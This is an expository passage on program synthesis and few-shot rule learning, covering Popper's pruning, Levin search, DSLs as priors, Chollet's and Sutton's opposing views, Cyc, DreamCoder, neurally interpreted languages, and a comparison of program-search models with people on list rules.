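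A program can also fit the whole spreadsheet for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted page counts only for links to his pictures directory. The tool's program produced the right results by checking whether each link had six slashes, which happened to be true of exactly those links.

### Learning from failed programs

Inductive logic programming takes positive examples, which its logical rules must accept, negative examples, which they must reject, and relations that people supply, such as "B is the first item of list A". *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) describes Popper, a system that generates a candidate program, tests it, and uses any failure to rule out other candidates. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by refuting hypotheses.

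One worked example has eight candidate programs for finding the last item of a list. The positive examples give "a" as the last letter of "laura" and "e" as the last letter of "penelope". The negative examples wrongly give "m" for "emma" and "e" for "james".

Popper first tries "the last item is the first item", which accepts neither positive example. Adding conditions to a rule can only make it accept less, so Popper also discards two candidates that add conditions to this one. Next it tries "the last item is the second item". This happens to be right for both "laura" and "penelope", but it also wrongly accepts "m" as the last item of "emma". Adding an alternative rule can only make a program accept more, so Popper discards two more candidates that add a rule to this one. It then tries "reverse the list and take the first item", which fits all the examples, having run three of the eight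 programs.

The savings matter because the space is enormous. Cropper and Morel derive a formula for its size. For example, suppose there are five relations with two arguments each, and a rule can have up to four variables and three conditions. Each relation can take its variables in 16 ways, which makes 80 possible conditions and 85,400 possible sets of up to three conditions. The conclusion of the rule also has 16 forms, so there are about 1.4 million possible rules. That gives about 930 billion programs of at most two rules, and over 400 quadrillion of at most three.

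Cropper and Morel compared Popper with a version of itself that discards only the failed program. On ten list tasks, with ten positive and ten negative examples each, Popper learned accurate programs for all ten, taking between 0.2 and 36 seconds on each. The other version did not solve six of them within five minutes. It took 159 seconds to learn to check that every number in a list is even, while Popper took four.

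In another experiment, a player wins by pressing a certain ten of 200 buttons. Popper found the right rule among about 10^16 candidates within a minute. The task makes this much easier because almost every wrong button is missing from some winning example, so testing that button alone eliminates every rule that includes it. That leaves about a thousand subsets of the ten right buttons. Each extra button in the true rule still doubles the number of subsets.

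Pruning has drawbacks. On the task of finding duplicates in a list, Popper spent 25 of its 36 seconds expanding its constraints into the explicit form its solver needs. It also slowed down as Cropper and Morel allowed more variables or rules. The 2020 version couldn't handle wrongly labelled examples, though later versions can.

### How much does extra pruning save?

Some rules are worth discarding before checking whether they fit. *Efficient Rule Induction by Ignoring Pointless Rules* (Cropper and Cerna, 2025) extends Popper to find two kinds. A reducible rule contains a condition that follows from its other conditions, such as "A is odd and A is a whole number". An indiscriminate rule contains a condition that excludes none of the negative examples. If every negative example is below ten, for instance, the condition "A is less than ten" is useless.

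Once the new system, Reducer, finds such a rule, it also discards longer rules that contain it, but only if every variable in the redundant condition also appears elsewhere in the rule. This guarantees that the condition stays redundant. Otherwise, adding conditions could make it useful. For example, "X is in the list and Y is in the list" has a redundant condition because X and Y can be the same item, but adding "X is greater than Y" makes both conditions useful.

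Cropper and Cerna ran Popper and Reducer on 449 tasks, including lists, games and simple visual puzzles, with a limit of one hour per task. Reducer was significantly faster on 96 tasks and slower on four. Where it was faster, it saved 28 minutes on average, which understates the gain because Popper often reached the time limit. Checking for pointless rules took 2% of the learning time on average and 80% in the worst case. Accuracy rose significantly on six tasks and fell on five. Little change is expected, because Reducer only removes programs that cannot be the best.

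On the other 349 tasks, there was no significant difference in speed.

The largest gap was in learning the legal moves of a sliding-tile puzzle, where Reducer finished in 12 seconds and Popper had not finished after an hour. Both systems found rules that were 100% accurate, but Popper was still checking that no better program existed. If the user wants a guarantee that a program is the best one, a search can spend much of its time checking after it has found a good program.

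### Ruling out unfinished programs

A searcher can sometimes reject a program before completing it. In the x, 1 and 2 language, every leaf is at least 1 on the example inputs, so adding or multiplying never makes a number smaller. Since x × x is 25 when x is 5, no program containing it can return 11 for that input. The searcher can therefore drop x × x without building anything larger from it.

Abstract interpretation makes this kind of reasoning systematic. It replaces the unknown parts of a program with the range of values they could take, then calculates the range of possible outputs. Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani (2024), in *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation*, use it to choose numerical thresholds. In their example, a program labels video frames of two mice as "sniffing" when the distance between the mice is at most some threshold between 0 and 100. The mice are 101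 units apart in a frame without sniffing and 65 units apart in a frame with it.

For a threshold between 0 and 50, the program labels neither frame as sniffing, so its accuracy is exactly one half. Between 50 and 100, the accuracy could be anything from one half to one, so the searcher splits this range. Any threshold from 75 to 100 gets both frames right, so the search can stop there without trying any threshold from the lower half.

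Someone must first work out how each operation acts on ranges. If an operation's output always moves in one direction as its input grows, calculating the two ends of the range is enough. For other operations, the ranges can be so wide that they rule nothing out, and the extra calculation doesn't help. People also had to supply the λ² searcher's rule that "map" never changes the length of a list, which is the same kind of reasoning.

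### Changing programs at random

Random search starts with a program, makes a small change and usually keeps the new version if it scores better. Evolutionary search, also called genetic programming, keeps a population of programs, copies the better ones with random changes and swaps parts between them. Both need only a language and a way to score programs, so they also work where reasoning backwards or about ranges is impossible.

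A score can lead a search into a dead end, though. Suppose the score is the total distance between a program's outputs and the correct ones, 7 and 11. The program (x + 2) + 2 returns 7 and 9, so it is off by 2. No single change to a leaf or operator reduces this distance, so a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck, even though the solution is two changes away. If it also accepts changes that leave the score the same, it can move to (x × 2) + 2, which returns 8 and 12, and then to (x × 2) + 1.

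Some tasks, such as the hidden rule about ten positions in a string of 100 bits, give no useful score, so random changes amount to guessing. A random search also cannot show that no shorter program exists.

### Levin search

Every program in the x, 1 and 2 language finishes. A language with recursion contains programs that run forever, and no general method can identify them all. Cropper and Morel cut off each test after 0.1 seconds, but any fixed limit may reject a correct program that is slow.

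In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that needs no fixed limit and works for any problem where a computer can check a proposed answer. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a 2^−l share of the time, the same weight Solomonoff used in his prior. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs for 2^i × 2^−l steps, so each new phase doubles the time.

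Suppose that a program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the check. It gets enough time in the first phase where 2^i is at least 2^l × t, and because the phases double, 2^i is then less than twice that amount. The shares add up to no more than one, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps. All the earlier phases together take less than that. Leaving aside the cost of switching between programs,

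```
total steps  <  4 × 2^l × t
```

The bound on search time doubles with each added bit of program length and with each doubling of the running time. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps is therefore easier to find than a 30-bit program that runs for ten. The sum l + log₂ t, where l is the program's length in bits and t is its running time in steps, is called Levin complexity and measures how hard a solution is to find with this search.

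On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the bound for a program that runs for 1,000 steps is about four seconds if the program is 20 bits long, 51 days if it is 40 bits and 146,000 years if it is 60 bits.

Levin search is nevertheless optimal in a technical sense. The factor 2^l depends on the program's length l and not on the size of the input, so the search is slower than the best program only by a constant factor. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* acknowledges that this constant may be huge. *The program is still there* (2026) reports that in 2002 Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to five for programs with a provable time limit. But his algorithm also needs extra time that doesn't depend on the input and grows exponentially with the lengths of the program and the proof.

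A cleverer general method might avoid the exponential search time, and nobody has proved otherwise without assumptions. The bound in *The program is still there* depends on the exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely held conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponential time in the worst case. Results that don't rely on such an assumption are much weaker. Brandt proved in 2024 that no algorithm can decide questions about Levin complexity in linear time, but that result concerns measuring the complexity of a solution, not finding the program.

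### Examples are cheap and length is expensive

Search needs fewer examples but more computation, and that computation grows much faster with program length than with the number of examples. Popper's learning time rose only linearly as Cropper and Morel increased the number of examples to 20,000. In the 16-primitive language, each extra symbol adds four bits to the program and so multiplies the work of Levin search by 16.

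Merging, learning from failures and reasoning about ranges can reduce the work enormously, but the gains depend on the task, and the number of remaining programs usually still grows exponentially. A machine a thousand times as fast extends the reach of Levin search by only about ten bits, or two and a half symbols. A better language can help far more. If a single operation replaced six symbols, the program would be five symbols shorter and the search would be hundreds of thousands of times as fast, even after allowing for the slightly larger vocabulary.

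## Where does a program searcher's prior knowledge come from?

The choice of operations strongly affects search speed, and people usually make that choice with the tasks in mind. Feser and colleagues gave λ² "map" and "filter", which list programs often need, and Gulwani left out ways of describing text that would have slowed his algorithm down. Every such choice makes some rules short to write and others long. Since the searcher favours short programs, it also favours the rules that its designer made easy to express, so a DSL is a prior whether or not its designer thinks of it as one.

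### One rule in two languages

The doubling rule shows how strong this prior can be. Suppose that the 16 symbols of the earlier language include everything the recursive program needs, with the input list xs as one of them. If we write each operation in front of its arguments, the program is

```
if empty xs  xs  put head xs  put head xs  self tail xs
```

Here "put" places an item at the front of a list, and "self" is the program calling itself. The program has 13 symbols of four bits each, so it is 52 bits long. It needs no end marker, because it is complete as soon as every operation has its arguments.

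Adding a 17th symbol, D, which stands for "the input list with every item written twice", turns the doubling rule into a one-symbol program.

| | 16 symbols | 17 symbols, with D |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per symbol | 4 | 4.09 |
| Cost of the doubling program | 52 bits | 4.09 bits |
| Its prior weight | 1 in 4.5 quadrillion | 1 in 17 |
| Examples the weighted Occam bound asks for (10% error, 95% confidence) | 390 | 58 |
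| Cost of any other 13-symbol program | 52 bits | 53.1 bits |

If the program runs for 1,000 steps, the bound on Levin search's running time falls from about 570 years to less than a tenth of a millisecond. But the searcher has learned almost nothing, because a person built the answer into the programming language.

D also makes every program that doesn't use it slightly longer in bits. A 13-symbol program now takes 1.1 more bits, which cuts its weight by more than half. One extra symbol does little harm, but with 256 symbols each takes eight bits, so a 13-symbol program made only of the original ones takes 104 bits instead of 52. A designer therefore can't simply add an operation for every rule that might come up.

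A language can favour a wrong rule just as easily. If the 17th symbol instead meant "double the items if the list has fewer than ten, otherwise leave the list unchanged", that rule would take 4.09 bits to encode and the correct one would take 53.1. The searcher would then return the faulty rule however many short lists the user supplied.

### How far do two languages agree?

A theorem from the 1960s limits how much two general-purpose languages can disagree. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program in language U that produces x. The invariance theorem states that for any two such languages U and V there is a constant c, the same for every x, with

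```
K_U(x)  ≤  K_V(x) + c
```

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in U that reads and runs V programs. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x. Its length is K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter, which is c.

The theorem requires that a program in U can contain another program's text as data without wasting bits. The two list languages above don't meet this condition, because the 17th symbol adds more bits the longer the program is. Very small languages may be unable to express some rules.

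Even where the theorem applies, c can be large. An interpreter of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, makes c equal to 8,000. The theorem would then allow a rule that takes 52 bits in one language to take up to 8,052 in the other. Under the weighted Occam bound, at 10% error, each extra bit of program length raises the number of examples needed by about seven, so 8,000 bits raise it by about 55,000. That makes the guarantee useless to someone with three examples, though it hardly matters to someone with ten million.

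With enough varied examples, the choice of language stops mattering, because only finitely many programs are shorter than the right one in any given language, and each wrong one eventually fails on some example. But after three examples, many wrong programs still fit, and which program the searcher returns depends on how the language ranks them.

### Chollet's case for building in human priors

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this problem central to his definition of intelligence. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task reveals little about a system's ability to learn, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with training data. Adding D to a language buys the doubling rule with knowledge. Training a network on a million lists buys it with data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which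 a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. Leaving out the weight that he gives to each task, the formula is roughly

```
intelligence = average over tasks of

               skill × generalisation difficulty
               ---------------------------------
                      priors + experience
```

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that solves the task. "Priors" is the share of that program which the system contains at the start. If we use the two small languages as a rough stand-in, a searcher with D starts with about 92% of the doubling rule. "Experience" adds up how much each example reduces the part still missing, so if a learner has what it needs after ten of a hundred examples, the other ninety don't count. "Generalisation difficulty" is the share of the solution that someone would still have to write,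 given the starting system and the shortest program that fits the training examples.

Nobody can compute these scores exactly, because no general method finds shortest programs. Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficiency in acquiring skill, though he accepts that such efficiency is a sign of it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only valid one.

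He does not expect the shortest program that fits the examples to generalise well. Suppose the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". The rule "x is greater than 0" fits both, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, turns out to be "true". A program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, although it is longer. But a program's length depends on the language. If "copy the label of the nearest stored point" were a primitive, that program would be short too.

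Chollet takes his primitives from developmental psychology. According to the theory of core knowledge, people are born with expectations about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. They expect objects, for instance, to hold together, go on existing when hidden and affect one another only by contact. Chollet argues that general AI systems should have these principles hard-coded. His benchmark ARC, a set of puzzles with about three example pairs of coloured grids each, assumes this knowledge and as little else as possible. To solve the puzzles, he suggests writing a language that expresses the core principles, searching it for programs that fit the examples, and choosing among them by simplicity or by a likelihood learned from earlier puzzles.

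Five years later, in a talk with Mike Knoop, his partner in running a prize competition for ARC, Chollet described a way to make such a search practical. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, propose training a neural network to guess quickly and approximately where in the space of programs a solution lies, and leaving the exact checking to the search. Chess players similarly calculate only the few moves that look promising. The network needs its own training data, so the proposal reduces computation partly by reintroducing background data.

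### Sutton's case against it

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), draws nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods that use growing computing power win in the end, and by a large margin. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, combined with learning by self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which built-in knowledge helps at first, then plateaus, and finally holds back progress.

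Sutton's argument counts against hand-built languages of the kind Chollet proposes. Sutton lists space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries as things that researchers should stop building in, and Chollet's core knowledge includes nearly all of them. Sutton does not object to search, which he names along with learning as one of the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's cases are strong evidence about problems where extra computation steadily improves results. A Go program has the rules of the game, can play itself millions of times and learns who won each time. A program searcher with three examples has no comparable source of feedback. Extra computation also helps it less, because each additional symbol in the program multiplies the work. When several programs fit the examples, no amount of computation can determine which one the user had in mind.

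Sutton's own examples also keep some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in a picture. This hand-designed assumption about space greatly reduces what the network has to learn. The practical question is therefore how much prior knowledge to write by hand and how to acquire the rest.

### What it cost to write down common sense

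In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down the everyday knowledge that people take for granted, in a system called Cyc. Examples in Lenat (1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. Few books state such things, because their authors assume that readers know them. He reports that a person-century of work had by then produced about a million hand-written rules.

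Cyc shows the work involved in building knowledge into a system by hand, though it doesn't test program search, because it deduces answers from its rules instead of searching for programs that fit examples. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how these rules were written. Cyc's staff took sentences such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asked what a reader must know to understand them. In this case, the reader must know that horses have heads and barns don't. The rule's writer then made it as general as possible, for example by changing "horses have heads" to "animals have heads", and checked it by hand before adding it. Related rules followed, such as that an animal normally has one head and keeps it for life.

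Good generalisations saved Cyc's staff a lot of work. They would have needed about a hundred million rules to record that a moose isn't a mouse, and so on for every pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they linked Cyc to the biological classification of species and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. Even so, Lenat and Marcus estimate that building Cyc, with its tens of millions of rules, took 2,000 person-years over four decades. Larger teams generally got less done overall.

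Cyc's knowledge also did not make its reasoning fast. Its general theorem prover can in principle work with any of its rules, but it ran out of time on over a million queries in a row. Lenat eventually switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. More than 1,100 specialised reasoners do the useful work, such as one for chains of locations and another for balancing chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, its staff often interviewed experts about their shortcuts and wrote another reasoner. People therefore had to supply much of the search strategy as well as the knowledge.

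Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost of building Cyc at $200 million for about 30 million rules, or less than seven dollars a rule. Lenat had predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, but Liu concludes that this never happened. Cyc did find commercial uses. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), it identified a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with its rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

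*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) holds that researchers still haven't settled how far a system can get without such common-sense knowledge. It also notes great progress on many of the tasks Lenat intended for Cyc, including translation and speech understanding. Most of that progress came from systems trained on data.

Gulwani's language for spreadsheets was narrow enough for people to write, and it worked. Writing knowledge by hand becomes a problem when the knowledge required has no clear boundary, so Cyc's failure to reach Lenat's goal doesn't show that small hand-made languages are a mistake.

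### Learning the language from solved tasks

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) starts with a small general language and builds a specialised one from the tasks it solves, repeating a three-phase cycle many times.

In the first phase, called waking, DreamCoder searches for programs that solve its training tasks. A neural network takes the examples for a task and predicts which primitives are likely to be useful, and the search tries programs in order of predicted probability. DreamCoder keeps up to five of the best solutions for each task.

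The second phase compresses those solutions. DreamCoder looks for pieces of code that several of them share and turns the most useful ones into new primitives. It decides whether to add a piece by comparing the total description length of the library of primitives and the solutions before and after the addition.

A simplified calculation shows why it needs more than one task. Suppose that ten solutions in the 16-symbol language each contain the same six-symbol piece and ten other symbols. Together they take 640 bits. Making the piece a primitive takes 24 bits for its definition and 4.09 bits for each of the 110 symbols now in the solutions, or about 474 bits, which saves 166 bits. With only one solution, adding the primitive raises the total from 64 bits to 69. By this measure, a rule that solves a single task, like D, usually isn't worth adding, though a human designer can add it anyway.

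Programs often share code that is hidden by the way they are written. Two of DreamCoder's early programs doubled each number in a list and subtracted one from each number. Both used recursion, but their common part, "map", appeared only after DreamCoder rewrote them in an equivalent form. Feser and colleagues had given λ² this operation by hand. The programs could be rewritten in about 10^14 ways within the limits that Ellis and colleagues set, and a compact structure related to Gulwani's graphs represents them all with about a million nodes.

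The third phase, dreaming, trains the network. DreamCoder typically has only 100 to 200 tasks, which is too few, so it generates more by assembling random programs from its current library and running them to get examples. It then solves these invented tasks by search and trains the network to predict the solutions. Training is split evenly between invented and real tasks. As the library improves, the invented tasks become more varied and more like the real ones.

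Learning new primitives shortens the programs DreamCoder has to find, but it also adds choices at every step of the search. The neural network reduces the number of choices the search has to try. When Ellis and colleagues removed either the network or the compression step that creates the primitives, DreamCoder solved fewer new tasks.

### How well it worked and what it cost

The list experiment used 218 problems, each with 15 examples. DreamCoder trained on half of the problems and was tested on the rest. It built about 20 new primitives, with later ones using earlier ones. It first found "filter", then used that to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, then one that finds the nth largest, and finally a sorting program. The sorting program has five function calls in the learned language and 32 in the original. DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes, whereas Ellis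 and colleagues estimate that brute-force search in the original language would have taken more than 10^72 years.

For text editing, DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated tasks and then attempted 108 problems from a 2017 competition for program-search tools. Before training it solved 3.7% of them within ten minutes each, and after training 79.6%. The average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. With the competition's allowance of an hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the winner, CVC4. The organisers had written a separate set of operations for each problem, while DreamCoder used one learned library for all 108.

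DreamCoder solved nearly all the new tasks in drawing simple pictures and planning towers of blocks, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors.

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with less built-in knowledge. Starting with only arithmetic and basic list operations, it found programs for 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It built operations on vectors and a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. Another experiment started with little more than the operations of the original 1959 version of Lisp and a way to express recursion. DreamCoder solved all 20 programming tasks and built "map" and other standard list operations. This took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time. Both success rates are for the tasks that DreamCoder learned from,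 so they show that it can build a useful language but not how well that language works on new tasks.

In the last experiment, Ellis and colleagues left out built-in operations such as "map", and 20 introductory exercises then took a year of processor time. They conclude that learning everything from scratch is probably not the best route and suggest starting with even richer libraries. They also acknowledge that all their tasks have neat symbolic solutions, whereas most real data are messier.

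Later library learners mainly improved the compression phase. Stitch, which Matthew Bowers and colleagues published in 2023, searches directly for the most useful shared pieces instead of storing huge numbers of rewritten programs. It is thousands of times faster than DreamCoder's method and needs far less memory. Another 2023 system, babble, uses equalities that people supply, such as x + 1 = 1 + x, to recognise shared code written in different ways. Both can compress only programs that another system has already found.

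### A language inside a neural network

In DreamCoder the primitives are ordinary code, and people supply the first ones. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) has 512 symbols. One always means "skip this step", and the others mean nothing before training. One network reads the task examples and writes a short sequence of symbols. A second network, the interpreter, starts with the input list and changes it once for each symbol. Training adjusts both networks together so that the final list matches the correct output. A small penalty on using many different symbols encourages NLI to reuse symbols.

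NLI learns the meaning of every symbol except the skip symbol from input-output pairs alone. On tasks that shift a list to the left, symbol 231 came to mean "shift by one" and symbol 476 "shift by two". NLI represented a shift of four as 231, 476, 231.

When NLI gets a new task, it uses the first network's answer as the starting point for a search. Because every step is smooth, the search can measure how a small change to the program would affect the error on the task examples, and adjust the program to reduce it. Macfarlane and colleagues ran 100 such adjustments from each of 1,024 starting points, or from each of 8,192 for the hardest of their three main tests.

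In the first test, NLI was trained on shifts of one to five places and tested on shifts of six to ten. In the second, it was trained on shifts of seven, eight and nine places and tested on shifts of one, two and three. In the third, it was trained on single operations, such as reversing a list, and tested on combinations of them. NLI got 99%, 100% and 91% of the new cases right with the search, and 0%, 0% and 17% without it. The other methods, which included adjusting a network's weights on the task examples, scored at most 3% on the first two tests and 29% on the third.

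These tests increased the size of the shift or the number of operations, but the lists always had 20 items, so NLI, unlike He and Wu's networks, was not tested on longer inputs. Applying the same interpreter once per symbol was essential to NLI's success. When Macfarlane and colleagues removed the repetition, accuracy on the new cases fell from 97% to nearly zero.

NLI was also tested on DeepCoder, a benchmark of short programs that operate on lists. It trained on programs of up to four lines and then had to work out the effect of five-line ones. It handled these longer programs better than an earlier network that represents a whole program as a single set of numbers. Overall, NLI, which trained only on inputs and outputs, was competitive with a system that also had the correct programs during training.

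NLI's language is still more limited than DreamCoder's. Its symbols cannot take arguments, so "add 3" and "add 4" need different symbols or combinations of them, and its programs have no branches.

### How many tasks does a learned language need?

DreamCoder learned its list library from 109 tasks with 15 examples each, or 1,635 input-output pairs. Even at 20 numbers per pair, that would be about 33,000 numbers. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), hundreds of millions of times as much.

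Much of this difference comes from the breadth of what the models learn. A pretrained language model can work on almost any subject that people write about, while a DreamCoder library covers one kind of task. Learning a thousand kinds of task from 150 examples each would take only 150,000 examples. If each kind needed DreamCoder's usual amount of computation, the total would be roughly 55 to 270 years of processor time, which a large data centre could supply in a day. The obstacle is finding a thousand areas where the tasks have short solutions and the starting language is good enough for the search to solve the first few, since DreamCoder needs some solutions to compress.

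NLI shows how the amount of training data grows when people supply fewer operations. For DeepCoder, Macfarlane and colleagues generated 11.6 million training tasks, about 100,000 times as many as DreamCoder had for lists, although an appendix to their paper gives the number as two million. NLI started without "map", "filter" or any other list operation, so it had to learn from these tasks what its symbols should do.

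People's choice of operations still shaped what NLI learned. Macfarlane and colleagues made the tasks by generating programs in the DeepCoder language and running them to get inputs and outputs. People had chosen the language's operations, which include "map", "filter" and "sort". NLI never received the programs, but their operations determined which patterns appeared in its data.

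## Who learns more from few examples in tests on lists and text?

To compare program search fairly with data-driven learning, we have to test every learner on the same rules with the same task examples, and count what each one had before it started. Rule and colleagues ran a test of this kind on people and computer models, using list rules that include the doubling rule.

The researchers wrote 250 rules for turning one list of numbers into another. They recruited 498 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and dropped 106 who had rushed, repeated the same answer many times or got fewer than ten answers right. Dropping low scorers raises the average, so they repeated the experiment on another website, where the same criteria excluded only one person and accuracy was higher than in the first group.

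Each person worked on ten rules, with eleven trials for each. In every trial the computer showed an input list, the person typed the whole output they predicted, and the computer showed the correct output, which stayed on the screen. The first prediction was therefore a guess, and the last came after ten examples.

The models attempted only the first 100 rules, which a small programming language could express, and 389 of the remaining people had worked on at least one of these. People's average accuracy was 52%, ranging from 4% on the hardest rule to 87% on the easiest. Rule and colleagues count a rule as acquired once all of a person's later predictions are right. Within eight trials, at least half of the people had acquired 54% of the rules. Of the 259 people who described their programming experience, 151 had none, and they averaged 49% accuracy, compared with 53% for the 38 with substantial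 experience. All the participants had a lifetime's practice in counting, ordering and spotting repetition, so they had more to go on than ten task examples.

### Programs that revise programs

Rule and colleagues call their model MetaProgram Learner (MPL). Besides ordinary primitives such as "head" and "tail", MPL has eight metaprimitives, which take a program and return a revised one. One copies the task examples into the program, another introduces recursion, and a third, AntiUnify, merges similar rules by replacing the parts that differ with variables. A metaprogram is an expression built from primitives and metaprimitives. When MPL runs a metaprogram on the examples, it gets an ordinary program.

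For the doubling rule, MPL can start from an empty program and apply three metaprimitives. Here F stands for the unknown rule, and the bar again means "put these items in front of that list":

```
MemorizeAll    F[1, 3, 9, 7]    = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]

Recurse        F[1 | [3, 9, 7]] = [1, 1 | F[3, 9, 7]]
               F[3 | [9, 7]]    = [3, 3 | F[9, 7]]
               F[9 | [7]]       = [9, 9 | F[7]]
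               F[7 | []]        = [7, 7 | F[]]
               F[]              = []

AntiUnify      F[x | y]         = [x, x | F(y)]
               F[]              = []
```

MemorizeAll copies the example into the program. Recurse then splits this long equation into several short ones, on the assumption that each input item accounts for two output items. AntiUnify compares the short equations piece by piece. The first item on the left-hand side is 1, 3, 9 and 7 in turn, so AntiUnify replaces it with a variable, x. The same sequence of numbers appears twice on the right-hand side, so x replaces it in both places. The rest of the list also varies in the same way on both sides, so it becomes y.

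Even the first short equation allows 15 choices of which parts to turn into variables, and most of them give a wrong rule, such as F[x | y] = [x, 1 | F(y)]. A searcher without AntiUnify would have to try these choices. AntiUnify finds the right one directly because it uses the other equations to work out which parts vary together.

Another of the rules puts together items 3, 2 and 1 of the input, the number 4, and then items 5 and 7. About half of the people never worked it out. MPL can find it with just MemorizeAll and AntiUnify:

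```
F[7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] = [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]
F[1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1]       = [8, 7, 1, 4, 5, 1]
```

The first output item matches the third input item in both examples (0 in one, 8 in the other), so both become the same variable. The fourth output item is 4 in both examples, so it stays a 4. But the fourth input item happens to be 2 in both, so a rule based on these two examples alone would apply only to lists with a 2 in fourth place. The next example that people received has a 3 there, which removes the restriction.

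MPL still has to find a suitable metaprogram. It makes random changes and usually keeps those that improve a score. The score rewards fitting the examples and penalises the length of both the metaprogram and the program it produces. The penalty on the program's length matters because MemorizeAll on its own is a very short metaprogram that fits every example but does not generalise. Removing either penalty made MPL much worse.

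### How six models compared with people

Every model received the same examples as the people, in the same order. All of them except Codex used roughly the same primitives.

| Model | How it searches | Search per trial | Background data | Rules acquired, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPL | Random changes to metaprograms | 500,000 steps | None | Matched people |
| Fleet | Random changes to programs | 500,000 steps | None | Matched people |
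| Enumerate | Programs in order of length | Over a million steps | None | At or below the 25th percentile |
| Metagol | Logical rules built from eight templates | Over a billion steps | None | At or below the 25th percentile |
| RobustFill | A neural network proposes programs | About 10,000 programs | 1.6 million random programs | At or below the 25th percentile |
| Codex | A language model writes Python code | One program | Hundreds of billions of tokens of text, billions of lines of code | About the 25th percentile |

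Three quarters of the people beat a score at the 25th percentile. Enumerate and Metagol search exhaustively, and most of the rules need programs too long for them to find even with tens of millions of steps. Fleet and MPL instead build on partly successful programs.

Of the two best models, MPL needed far less search than Fleet. When Rule and colleagues cut the budget to 5,000 steps per trial, MPL still acquired rules at 84% or more of its earlier rate, while Fleet's rate fell sharply. With only ten steps per trial, MPL had overtaken Enumerate, Metagol and RobustFill after five trials. Counting steps favours MPL somewhat, because one metaprimitive can rewrite a whole program, but this alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

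MPL's advantage comes from its built-in knowledge and is lost on rules that this knowledge doesn't cover. MPL found a non-recursive solution in 97.0% of runs on rules that need no recursion, but a recursive solution in only 34.4% of runs on recursive rules. It never made a correct prediction for twelve rules, all of them recursive, and it had no relevant metaprimitive for eleven of these. The twelve included finding the largest number in a list, adding up a list and reversing a list, on which people scored well above 50%.

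Rule and colleagues also chose most of the 100 problems to emphasise kinds of reasoning that suit MPL's metaprimitives, because they wanted to test whether such operations speed up learning. That is a reasonable design for their question, but we can't tell from the results whether MPL would match people on rules that somebody else had chosen. They deliberately kept the shared language sparse, with no "map" or "filter", and they expect that richer primitives would have helped every model.

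Codex had by far the most background data and did not do well, but the tests used it in a weak way. It wrote only one program per trial and never ran the program on the examples to check it.

### Five proposals against 500,000 steps

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, put a language model inside a search. Their system keeps a small pool of hypotheses, each a short English description with Python code that carries it out. When a new example arrives, the language model, GPT-4, proposes new hypotheses based on the examples and the current pool. The system runs the code, gives more weight to hypotheses that fit the examples and have short descriptions, and drops the weak ones.

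With five proposals per example, this system predicted which of the 250 rules people would find easy or hard far better than Rule and colleagues' searcher did with 500,000 steps. Its learning curves were also the closest to people's on 70 of 100 rules. On about half of the other 30, the hand-built searcher was closest, and on the rest it was a version of the language-model system that processed all the examples at once.

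These figures measure how closely a model resembles people, so a model scores higher partly by failing where people fail. The comparison on 250 rules also puts MPL at a disadvantage, because Rule and colleagues built its language for the first 100.

The result still matters for search effort, because people can't consider many hypotheses either. Rule and colleagues found that the median response took 14.7 seconds. If considering an idea takes half a second to a second, a person has time for only about 15 to 30 before answering. Piriyakulkij and colleagues show that a few proposals can be enough if they come from a good source.

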